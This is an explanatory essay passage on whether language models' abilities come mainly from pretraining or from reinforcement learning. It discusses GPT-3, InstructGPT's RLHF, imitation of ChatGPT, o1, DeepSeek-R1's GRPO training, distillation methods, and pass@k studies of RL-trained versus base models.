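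Nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically for any of these tasks, and most of its abilities improved smoothly with model size. It got only about a tenth of five-digit additions right and could almost never spell a word backwards, but it was reasonable to think that a bigger model would overcome such failures too.

Brown and colleagues were more cautious than many of their readers, writing that scaling up pure prediction was "likely to hit limits". This was because the training loss gives every token equal weight regardless of its importance, and because useful assistants may need to take actions towards a goal as well as make predictions. They suggested remedies that included learning the objective from people and fine-tuning with RL.

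### The argument that prediction has no human ceiling

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued against the common assumption that a model trained on human writing could become at most as capable as the best human writers. He argued that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. A scientist can write the results section of a paper by recording what happened in an experiment, but a model that predicts the section from the introduction has to know how that part of the world works. News stories similarly report events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen.

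Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023. He argued that to predict the next token well, a model has to understand the reality that produced the text. He also suggested getting past human performance by asking a sufficiently good model what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists.

One of Yudkowsky's examples shows both the strength and the weakness of the argument. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes, as in "8633, 89, 97". The writer only had to choose 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right has to predict 89 straight after 8633, which requires factoring the number. With primes of 300 digits, no known method on an ordinary computer could do this within the lifetime of the universe. A model that can't factor the number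 has to spread its probability over all the possible primes, which gives it a loss of about 680 nats on the first factor of each line. A model that could factor it would have almost no loss there. The loss therefore keeps rewarding improvement far beyond human ability.

Training on such pages may not teach a model to factor. Suppose a collection of 10 trillion tokens contains 1,000 of these lines. Learning to factor would lower the total loss by 680,000. Improving the prediction of every token by 0.001 would lower it by 10 billion, about 15,000 times as much, so small improvements on ordinary words matter far more. The model could also get the full benefit of factoring on the training text by memorising the 1,000 answers, which would take about 120 kilobytes. And it has to answer immediately, with a fixed amount of calculation per token, because the page leaves no room for working between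 the product and its factors.

The discussion of Yudkowsky's post included another example of this, a version of rock paper scissors in which a player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move before choosing. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which makes the game harder than proving a famous theorem. Yet a player trained on it would almost certainly learn to choose at random and win a third of the time. How hard a task is to do perfectly is a poor guide to what a learner will pick up from it.

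Prediction works better in the factoring example if the numbers are small and the examples plentiful. A program can print millions of products of small primes, too many to memorise, so a model can best lower its loss by learning some method of factoring. Guillaume Lample and François Charton did something similar for calculus in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (2019). Differentiating a formula is routine but integrating one is hard, so they generated formulas, differentiated them, and trained a model to predict the original from the derivative. The model solved more of their test integrals than the commercial program Mathematica.

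Training on ordinary text can also sometimes produce models that outperform experts. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues gave language models and neuroscientists pairs of abstracts, one real and one with its result altered, and asked which was real. The models were right 81% of the time and the experts 63%. The models had been trained on more text than any single expert has read, and on this task that evidently helped more than experience did.

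### Writing like the people one predicts

A model could have abilities beyond any author's and still not show them. Yudkowsky compared a good predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess their mistakes and includes those mistakes when she plays the part. The audience sees only the character's abilities, even though hers are greater. Likewise, if 30% of the replies to factoring questions on a website are wrong, a model that predicts the website perfectly will give a wrong reply 30% of the time, even if it can factor perfectly. DeepMind's network for predicting human Go moves had the same problem.

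Sutskever's proposal to ask for a wiser person only partly solves this. Ordinary people wrote the passages on the internet in which a very wise person speaks, so a faithful predictor would continue the prompt with an ordinary writer's idea of wisdom. Prompting helps a model write like its better sources, but getting it to use knowledge that none of its sources had may take further training. Yudkowsky's argument therefore doesn't remove the need for RL. If pretraining does build abilities that don't show in the model's text, something has to bring them out, and RL is one candidate.

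It also matters how a model reaches its answers. It might predict the outcome of a news story directly from patterns across millions of stories, or it might write out how a person would reason about the story and draw a conclusion from that. If the written reasoning works better, much of the model's useful ability comes from copying steps that people take, and it will probably stay fairly close to human level for some time. In this period, models did answer mathematics questions much better when prompted to reason step by step.

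Yudkowsky was right that the abilities of the people who wrote the text don't limit what the loss rewards, and even critics of his post accepted this. This point is a good answer to the claim that prediction must, in principle, stop at human level. But people who cited it as a reason to expect superhuman ability from pretraining also needed an estimate of how far a model would get with the available text and computation, and the argument doesn't provide one.

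### Learning from human preferences

Developers did use RL on language models in these years, but mostly to make them do what people asked. A base model continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions, as if continuing a list on a web page. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out to make GPT-3 follow instructions instead, and called the result InstructGPT.

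The researchers first hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with SFT. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers used RL on another 31,000 prompts to make the fine-tuned model's answers score higher with the reward model. This method is called RLHF, and ChatGPT's developers used much the same one.

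The contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had helpful examples in its prompt. Much of this preference came from RL, since they preferred InstructGPT to a version trained with SFT alone in about 73% of comparisons. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which was over 100 times as large. The small model can't have contained more knowledge than the large one, so the contractors must have been responding mainly to how well it followed instructions.

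On some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, the RL made the model worse. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the damage by mixing in more pretraining during RL. When OpenAI announced the models in January 2022, it said the training unlocked abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. The procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining, so the company thought it could teach the model little new.

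GPT-4 allowed a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI tested it before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the final model 74.0%. GPT-4 had scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored in the bottom tenth, and the abilities behind that result evidently came from pretraining.

This was strong evidence only about RLHF, though many people took it as evidence about RL in general. The reward in RLHF measures what people like, and a person comparing two fluent answers often can't tell which is correct. GPT-4 also had plenty of room to improve on tasks where answers are easy to check. It solved 3 of 45 hard programming problems from the practice site Leetcode. On the AMC 10, an American school mathematics contest, it scored 30 out of 150, which is what random guessing earns on average. Developers would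 soon use RLVR on tasks like these.

### Copying a stronger model

If pretraining supplies the ability and later training only brings it out, a weak model shouldn't gain much by imitating a strong one's answers. In early 2023 many people hoped it would. Several groups had fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's outputs and reported quality nearly equal to ChatGPT's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

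Human raters judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the imitators did no better than their base models on tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving. They had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time. After the most training, the imitator did so 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT did on a second try. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, whether or not the answers were right.

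The results on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, show when imitation did work:

| Model | No imitation | Trained on varied ChatGPT conversations | Trained on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | | |

Training on varied conversations lowered the scores, partly because a chatty style does poorly on a short-answer test. Training on questions like those in the test closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger model and ChatGPT. Imitation could therefore teach a particular skill but not broad knowledge, which is unsurprising given that the imitation data was about a thousandth the size of the pretraining data. Gudibande and colleagues also warned that training a model to copy answers it doesn't know teaches it to guess.

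"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" (2023), which studied models trained to imitate ChatGPT, concluded that open developers should build better base models. Using larger base models raised scores steadily, which supported the view that pretraining was what mattered. The finding doesn't rule out passing on ability through imitation. The successful distillation of 2024 and 2025 copied long chains of thought in subjects where answers can be checked, whereas ChatGPT's conversations contained mostly finished answers.

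### One internet

By late 2024, the doubts extended to pretraining itself. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and founded a new company, told the NeurIPS conference that December that pretraining as the field knew it would end. He said that computation keeps growing while data does not, because "we have but one internet", and he called data the fossil fuel of AI (*Pre training Is Dead*). According to a news report reproduced by Low (2024), he also expected the existing data to take AI further for a while.

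The scaling laws show why a shortage would hurt. Kaplan and colleagues combined the effects of text and model size in one formula:

L = [(N₀ / N)^0.8 + D₀ / D]^0.095

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and N₀ and D₀ are constants. Suppose the two terms in the brackets are equal, so that model size and text limit performance equally. If the amount of text then stays fixed, even an infinitely large model removes only one term, and the loss falls by about 6%. With 100 times the text and about 300 times the parameters, it would fall by 35%. These figures come from models that are tiny by today's standards, but at any size, more computation does little for pretraining without more text or better ways of learning from it.

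This argument is about the supply of text, so it supports the practical case for RL much better than the case in principle. If more text would make models more capable, imitation has run short of material but has not reached a ceiling. The argument also assumes that developers will keep using text in the same way, but they can choose it more carefully, generate more of it with other models, or find algorithms that learn more from each token. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever later dated the "age of scaling" to 2020–2025, but pretraining improved steeply again in 2026, according to OpenAI mostly because of long-term investment in research and computing power.

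In December 2024, few outsiders expected that. The successors Sutskever suggested in his talk included synthetic data and models that do more computation while answering. OpenAI had released the first prominent such model, o1, three months earlier, and had trained it with RL.

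## Reasoning models trained on checkable answers, 2024 and 2025

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. Earlier chat models usually began their answers at once unless a user asked for reasoning. o1 first wrote a long chain of thought, which OpenAI kept hidden apart from a summary, and only then answered. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), RL taught the model to refine its chain of thought, so that it would correct a mistake or drop an approach that wasn't working. The company compared o1 with GPT-4o, its general-purpose model at the time, and with o1-preview, an early version of o1:

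| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common answer of 64 attempts | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH (school competition problems) | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming), Elo rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

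The strongest models of 2026 score near the maximum on AIME, MATH and GPQA, so these older scores matter only as evidence about training methods.

More computation per question does not seem to be enough to explain o1's advantage over GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o 64 tries at every AIME problem and taking its most common answer raised its score by only about four points, and a single attempt by o1 scored 61 points above that.

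The gains varied by subject. On GPQA's physics questions, o1 scored 92.8% and GPT-4o scored 59.5%, but on the biology questions the scores were 69.2% and 61.6%. People who compared answers without knowing their source preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not on some language tasks. RL helped most on problems that need long chains of calculation and have answers that are easy to check.

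OpenAI also reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more RL and with more time to think, and that the limits on scaling this method differ substantially from those on pretraining. That was welcome news at a time of worry about running out of text, because RL mainly needs problems with checkable answers. But OpenAI described neither o1's base model nor its training data, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the gap to GPT-4o came from RL. (Its later figures on o1 and o3 at equal pretraining loss address this more directly.)

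### One problem, sixteen attempts

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1 on AIME. It also released the model's weights and a description of the method. Guo, Yang and colleagues published a revised account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), in *Nature* that September. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), the researcher Huan Sun called the model "quite influential" among people working on AI.

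The method was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), using the GRPO algorithm. DeepSeek illustrates the method with the problem of finding the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x when a > 1. Squaring both sides twice gives an equation with four roots, but only (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2 solves the original equation, so that is the correct sum. Adding all four roots without testing them gives the wrong answer, 0.

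Training starts by putting the question into a short template that asks for reasoning first and an answer after it. The template gives no advice on how to reason. The model then writes 16 attempts, drawing each token at random from its own probabilities so that the attempts differ. A program compares each final answer with the reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (The developers added a smaller matter, a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places, which the numbers below leave out.)

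GRPO then weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the standard deviation. DeepSeek calls this weight the *advantage*, Aᵢ. Suppose two of the 16 attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. If 14 had been right, the correct attempts would have had +0.38 and the wrong ones −2.65. The rarer outcome always gets the larger weight in absolute value, so a success on a hard problem counts for a lot, as does a failure on an easy one.

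The update then raises this quantity:

(1/16) Σᵢ min( ρᵢAᵢ , clip(ρᵢ) Aᵢ ) − β · (distance from a reference model)

ρᵢ is the probability of attempt i under the updated model, divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once an update has made a correct attempt more likely by the permitted factor, raising its probability further brings no benefit. This stops a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much at once. In one stage of R1's training, the developers set ε to 10, a very loose limit, because a tighter limit cut off learning at too many tokens. The last term, with strength β, penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, which the developers replaced every 400 steps.

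The updated model then attempts new questions, and the cycle repeats. The model comes to test its roots more often without being instructed to, because attempts that include this test are more likely to end in the right answer.

This kind of training depends on the model sometimes succeeding. If it solves a problem 15.6% of the time, which was the base model's average on AIME 2024, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 93% of the time. At a 1% success rate, that figure falls to 15%, and at 0.1%, to 1.6%. The model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems in most rounds, unless practice on easier ones first raises its chances of solving them.

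### R1-Zero

The most informative model in the project was the experimental R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying RL directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without SFT. DeepSeek skipped SFT on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would explore. The base model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

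The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists the reasoning questions that the developers collected for RL: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic puzzles. It also lists some bugs to fix in real software. The developers left out mathematical proofs because they had no dependable way to check them.

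Each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The run took about 101,000 GPU-hours, roughly 4% of the 2.8 million that DeepSeek had reported for training V3. The company priced the run at $202,000.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the developers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. The model's accuracy on the hardest level of MATH problems rose from about 55% to about 90%.

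The answers also grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, although the reward didn't depend on length. Longer reasoning was right more often, so RL made it more common. Part of the growth happened because the developers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. Both accuracy and length jumped at that point.

The longer answers contained more checking. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "however", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent over the run. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. On the square-root problem, an intermediate version of R1-Zero squared twice, reached the fourth-degree equation, interrupted itself with "Wait, wait" and re-examined its steps. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment", but the word counts are better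 evidence that the model's habits had changed.

One long attempt at a problem can also work better than many short ones that use more tokens in total. The longer technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a test on problems from 93 mathematics competitions of 2024. The finished R1 solved 61.8% of the problems and wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning on average, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Sixteen attempts by GPT-4o would use about 11,400 tokens, more than one by R1, yet a majority vote among them barely improved on a single attempt. According to the developers, this is because a model can find and fix its mistakes within one long attempt, but separate attempts can't build on one another.

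DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaGo more closely by searching through possible continuations and training a second model to judge unfinished solutions. This didn't work well at scale because text can continue in vastly more ways than a Go position, which allows at most a few hundred moves, and because the judging model was hard to train. R1-Zero therefore learned from complete attempts and their final results.

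RL also had drawbacks. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, and it scored 46.6% on a test of following formatting instructions, below the base model's 58.6%. The model improved on checkable questions, where training rewarded correct answers.

### How much of this was reinforcement learning

R1-Zero supports a stronger conclusion than o1 does because its base model is known. DeepSeek also trained that base model with ordinary SFT and RL to make its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, which scored 39.2% on AIME 2024. The gap between that score and R1-Zero's 77.9% can't come from a difference in pretraining.

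However, R1-Zero's base model had already been trained on examples of reasoning. Its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and the developers found that some web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that this material enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which RL could pick out the good ones.

They tested whether RL's gains depend on reasoning leaked from o1 by using Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1. After RL it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the version its makers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. So RL can produce an improvement without leaked reasoning from o1. But Qwen2-Math-7B had been trained on plenty of ordinary worked solutions, so the test doesn't show that RL could succeed without any human reasoning to start from.

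Model size also matters. DeepSeek's first trials, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful gain on AIME, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Larger base models then improved a great deal. The small Qwen model also improved, so size was probably not the only factor. Its concentrated mathematical training may have partly made up for its size.

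Leaked questions could also have inflated the AIME 2024 scores, because the problems had been public for months when DeepSeek collected its training text, which runs to July 2024. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions, about six million texts in mathematics alone, but acknowledges that paraphrases could have survived. AIME 2025 is a fairer test because it took place after R1's release. R1 solved 75% of the problems, while V3, built from the same base model, solved 22%, a gap that leaked questions can't explain.

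Guo and colleagues concluded that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation unlock it. Researchers dispute whether RL unlocks an existing ability or builds a new one, and separate experiments have addressed that question.

### Copying what reinforcement learning found

R1-Zero was hard to read, so DeepSeek trained R1 itself in alternating rounds of imitation and RL. The AIME 2024 scores after each round show how quickly imitation could pass on a skill that had come from RL:

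| Model | Training after the shared base model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 15.6% |
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9% |
| R1, first stage | SFT on a small set of reasoning examples | 59.0% |
| R1, second stage | RL | 74.0% |
| R1, third stage | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% |
| R1, finished | RL with a wider range of rewards | 79.8% |

The first round of SFT raised the score from 15.6% to 59.0% with only thousands of examples. To make them, DeepSeek had R1-Zero attempt problems, kept the correct and readable attempts, and rewrote them with the help of people and DeepSeek-V3. The gain depended on earlier RL, which had trained R1-Zero to produce good solutions.

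DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller models from other companies on the 800,000 examples, most of which were correct reasoning by a partly trained R1. It did not run RL on these models. The version with 32 billion parameters, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while the base model of the same size scored 47.0% after DeepSeek ran RL on it for more than 10,000 steps. The fine-tuned model also scored higher in programming (57.2% to 40.2%) and on science questions (62.1% to 55.0%). A fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME, three times GPT-4o's score.

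The models that imitated ChatGPT in 2023 had gained much less. R1's examples averaged about 5,400 tokens and totaled about 4.3 billion, almost 30 times as many as the largest dataset in the 2023 experiments.

Two experiments soon showed that far fewer examples could be enough. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it think longer by adding "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. In *LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning* (2025), Yixin Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 817 examples and reached 57.1%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gain over the starting model is unlikely to be chance.

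The sources of those examples matter more than their number. The reasoning in s1's examples came from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model. For LIMO, Ye and colleagues collected official solutions and solutions by human experts, had R1, a distilled version of R1 and an ordinary Qwen model write others, and then selected and edited the best. s1 was therefore distilled from a reasoning model, and LIMO was partly distilled from reasoning models.

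Neither experiment rules out that people could have written the examples. A thousand examples as long as R1's average mathematics example come to about six million tokens, or roughly 4.5 million words. Mathematicians thinking aloud at 150 words a minute would need about 500 hours to say that much. Published solutions are a poor substitute because they usually leave out false starts and checking. If training on that much recorded human thinking had the same effect on a model, RL would look much less necessary for this level of skill. LIMO came closest to such a test but mixed human solutions with machine-written ones.

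The model must also have learned a good deal before tuning. Ye and colleagues found that the same examples did much less for an earlier Qwen model of the same size, whose pretraining was weaker in mathematics. A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so they more likely teach a model to reason longer and more carefully with what it has already learned.

### A tireless expert: on-policy distillation

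In ordinary distillation, the student trains on texts that a better model wrote, so it sees few of the situations that its own mistakes lead to. Pomerleau found the same weakness with his van. *On-policy distillation* fixes this in the same way as DAgger, the algorithm in which the learner drives and an expert says what it should have done at each step.

Kevin Lu described the method in October 2025 in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, which names DAgger as an inspiration. The student writes an attempt, and a stronger teacher model reads it and computes the probability that it would have given to each token. The penalty at a token is

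log p(student) − log p(teacher)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher would have given it 0.03, the penalty is log 20, or about 3. If both gave 0.6, there is no penalty. The average penalty over what the student writes is the *reverse KL divergence*, which measures how far the student's behaviour is from the teacher's and is zero when the two behave identically.

The advantage over GRPO is that each token gets its own correction. One of Lu's examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, to which the answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as plain arithmetic. The teacher's penalties fell mostly on the words that began the wrong line of thought, and the final answer got almost none because it followed from them.

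A teacher model can comment on every token of an attempt in a single pass, which no human expert could do for millions of attempts. This can save a lot of compute. Lu cites Alibaba's results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after ordinary distillation. RL then raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU-hours, while using on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% with 1,800. These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher, where much of the RL had taken place.

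Lu's own experiment avoids that problem by using the same base model twice. Lu trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on mathematics, which took about 70 steps, and then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy caught up in fewer than ten steps, and Lu estimates that it needed 50 to 100 times less computation. It also came close to the teacher's score when all its training attempts answered the same question.

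In Lu's interpretation, RL uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy and very little to learn it. Once one model has found the strategy, another can learn it directly without repeating the search. Lu compares this to science, where a result that takes years to find may take an afternoon to teach.

Later work supports the idea that the teacher needs to have discovered something new. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of teacher from the same model family. A larger model from the same training process helped students only a little, even though it scored higher. A teacher that had gone through additional RL helped much more, and students closed a larger share of the gap to it.

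The researchers then reversed the process, using distillation to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through RL to imitate its own pre-RL version. The student lost almost exactly what it had gained. Its score fell to the same level when the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student. The student was copying the teacher's way of reasoning, whether or not it suited the student better.

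Li and colleagues also found that the teacher's corrections become less reliable further into a long attempt. That may limit the method on tasks that take hours, where a student's attempt can become very different from anything the teacher would have written. Even so, Alibaba, Xiaomi and Zhipu have all used on-policy distillation to train leading models, so imitation now replaces some of the RL they would otherwise have needed.

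All these results suggest that once some model has an ability, another can have it without RL training of its own. They don't show that the first model could have gained the ability without RL, because in Lu's experiment and in DeepSeek's the teacher's advantage came from RL. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly says that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

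### Does the copy generalise as well?

A model trained by imitation might match its teacher on familiar problems but fail when something changes. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* with a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets, with compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always stated which rule applied.

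Each task came in a version with text only and a version with images. The table gives success under the changed rules, measured for each step in the navigation task:

| Task | Before further training | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

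SFT made the models worse at the changed tasks in all four cases, while RL made them somewhat better. Navigation performance collapsed after SFT because every example in the training data used compass directions, and the model learned to give them even when the prompt asked for something else.

The title claims more than this evidence can support. Chu and colleagues used a single model with 11 billion parameters and two narrow tasks, and the best result in the changed card game was only 15%. The RL runs also began from a model that had already had some SFT, which they found necessary to get its answers into a stable format, so the study compares adding RL with adding more SFT. During RL the model could also revise an answer after reading the checker's response, so it practised correcting itself.

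The training examples also matter. A model that sees one rule thousands of times gets no evidence that rules can change. R1's distilled models learned from hundreds of thousands of varied problems. Their mathematics examples came from competitions held before 2023, yet the models still did well on the 2024 AIME. New competition problems are a smaller change than a new rule for counting cards, but solving them plainly takes more than memory. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, also attributes the gap partly to data and tries to close it by filtering the SFT examples.

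## Evidence that reinforcement learning brings out what pretraining taught

Guo and colleagues concluded from R1-Zero that RL unlocks potential the base model already has. A simple way to check this is to let the base model try each problem many times. If it sometimes reaches the answer, RL did not have to supply that ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a range of open models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

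### Many attempts at one problem

The measure they used is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model with a 0.001 probability of solving a problem on each attempt will almost always appear unable to solve it in an ordinary test, which allows one attempt. With 1,000 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

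Pass@k, averaged over many problems, can rank two models differently depending on k. Suppose a base model solves problems A and B 5% of the time each, while its RL-trained version solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 5% and the RL-trained model 45%. With 100 attempts, the base model averages 99% and the RL-trained model 50%.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. They compared models before and after RLVR, using Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The math problems ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to AIME 2024, and the models had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The researchers also tested programming and questions about images. For these they started from models that had already had SFT, because RL straight from a base model was unstable.

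With one attempt, the RL-trained models scored higher. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead after 128 attempts.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves with GRPO and followed its scores on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

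| Model | One attempt | At least one success in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 RL steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. The reduction is less certain than the gain. On MATH, the RL-trained model was one percentage point ahead of its base model after 150 steps, even with 256 attempts (97.2% to 96.2%), and three of the other five RL algorithms tested slightly beat the base model on the 821 problems. The evidence that many attempts erase RL's lead is stronger than the evidence that RL usually destroys ability.

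Base models solved almost every problem that their RL-trained versions solved. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the RL-trained model solved.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed well above its base model at every value of k. In these experiments, imitating a teacher extended what a model could do and RL did not, the reverse of what happened in Go. But the teacher had learned a good deal through RL, so the result is stronger evidence about how far RLVR takes a small model in a short run than about RL in general.

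Yue and colleagues suggest that this happens because RL trains a language model on its own attempts. Unlike a Go program in self-play, a language model has so many possible answers that it can find rewards only by staying close to what pretraining taught it, so it practises what it could already do. In their runs, the model made only eight attempts at each problem, so it would seldom succeed on the hardest ones.

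### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would have p = 0.001, as in the example above, and would get at least one correct answer on 63% of the problems with 1,000 attempts at each. A language model's guesses aren't uniform, but the calculation shows that a high pass@k on AIME proves little by itself.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the reasoning was sound behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. Among the remaining hard problems they could judge, the base model had a sound solution for five of six, and the RL-trained model for four of six.

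Six problems is a very small sample. The programming results are more convincing because the base models caught up there too, and a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

The researchers also tried to show that the base model could already produce the RL-trained model's solutions. On two AIME problems, they measured how well the base model predicted each solution, averaged over its tokens. It predicted the RL-trained model's solutions about as well as its own most typical ones.

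A solution can look typical of the base model on average, though, even if the model would almost never produce it. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens contains three decisive ones that the base model would each choose only 1% of the time. Those three add just 0.014 to the average loss per token, too little to notice, but the base model would get all three right only once in a million tries.

### When nobody can pick out the right attempt

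Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. On benchmarks, a program finds the correct attempt by comparing each one with the known answer, but people using the model don't usually have that answer, so they have to work out which attempt is correct.

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one, and it added only about four points to GPT-4o's AIME score.

Some work can be checked automatically, such as programs that have tests and formal proofs that software can verify line by line. On these tasks, a base model given a thousand attempts could in principle replace an RL-trained model given one, though it would use up to a thousand times as much computation to answer. This would be unacceptable on tasks where each attempt has consequences, such as sending an email or changing a company's database, because all thousand attempts would take effect.

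A model that is right 90% of the time instead of 0.1% is therefore much more useful in practice, even if it already had the ability before RL. Yue and colleagues agree that RLVR is very useful. Their results are evidence about where the ability came from, and help show whether RL, as developers now apply it, can take a model beyond what it learned by imitation.

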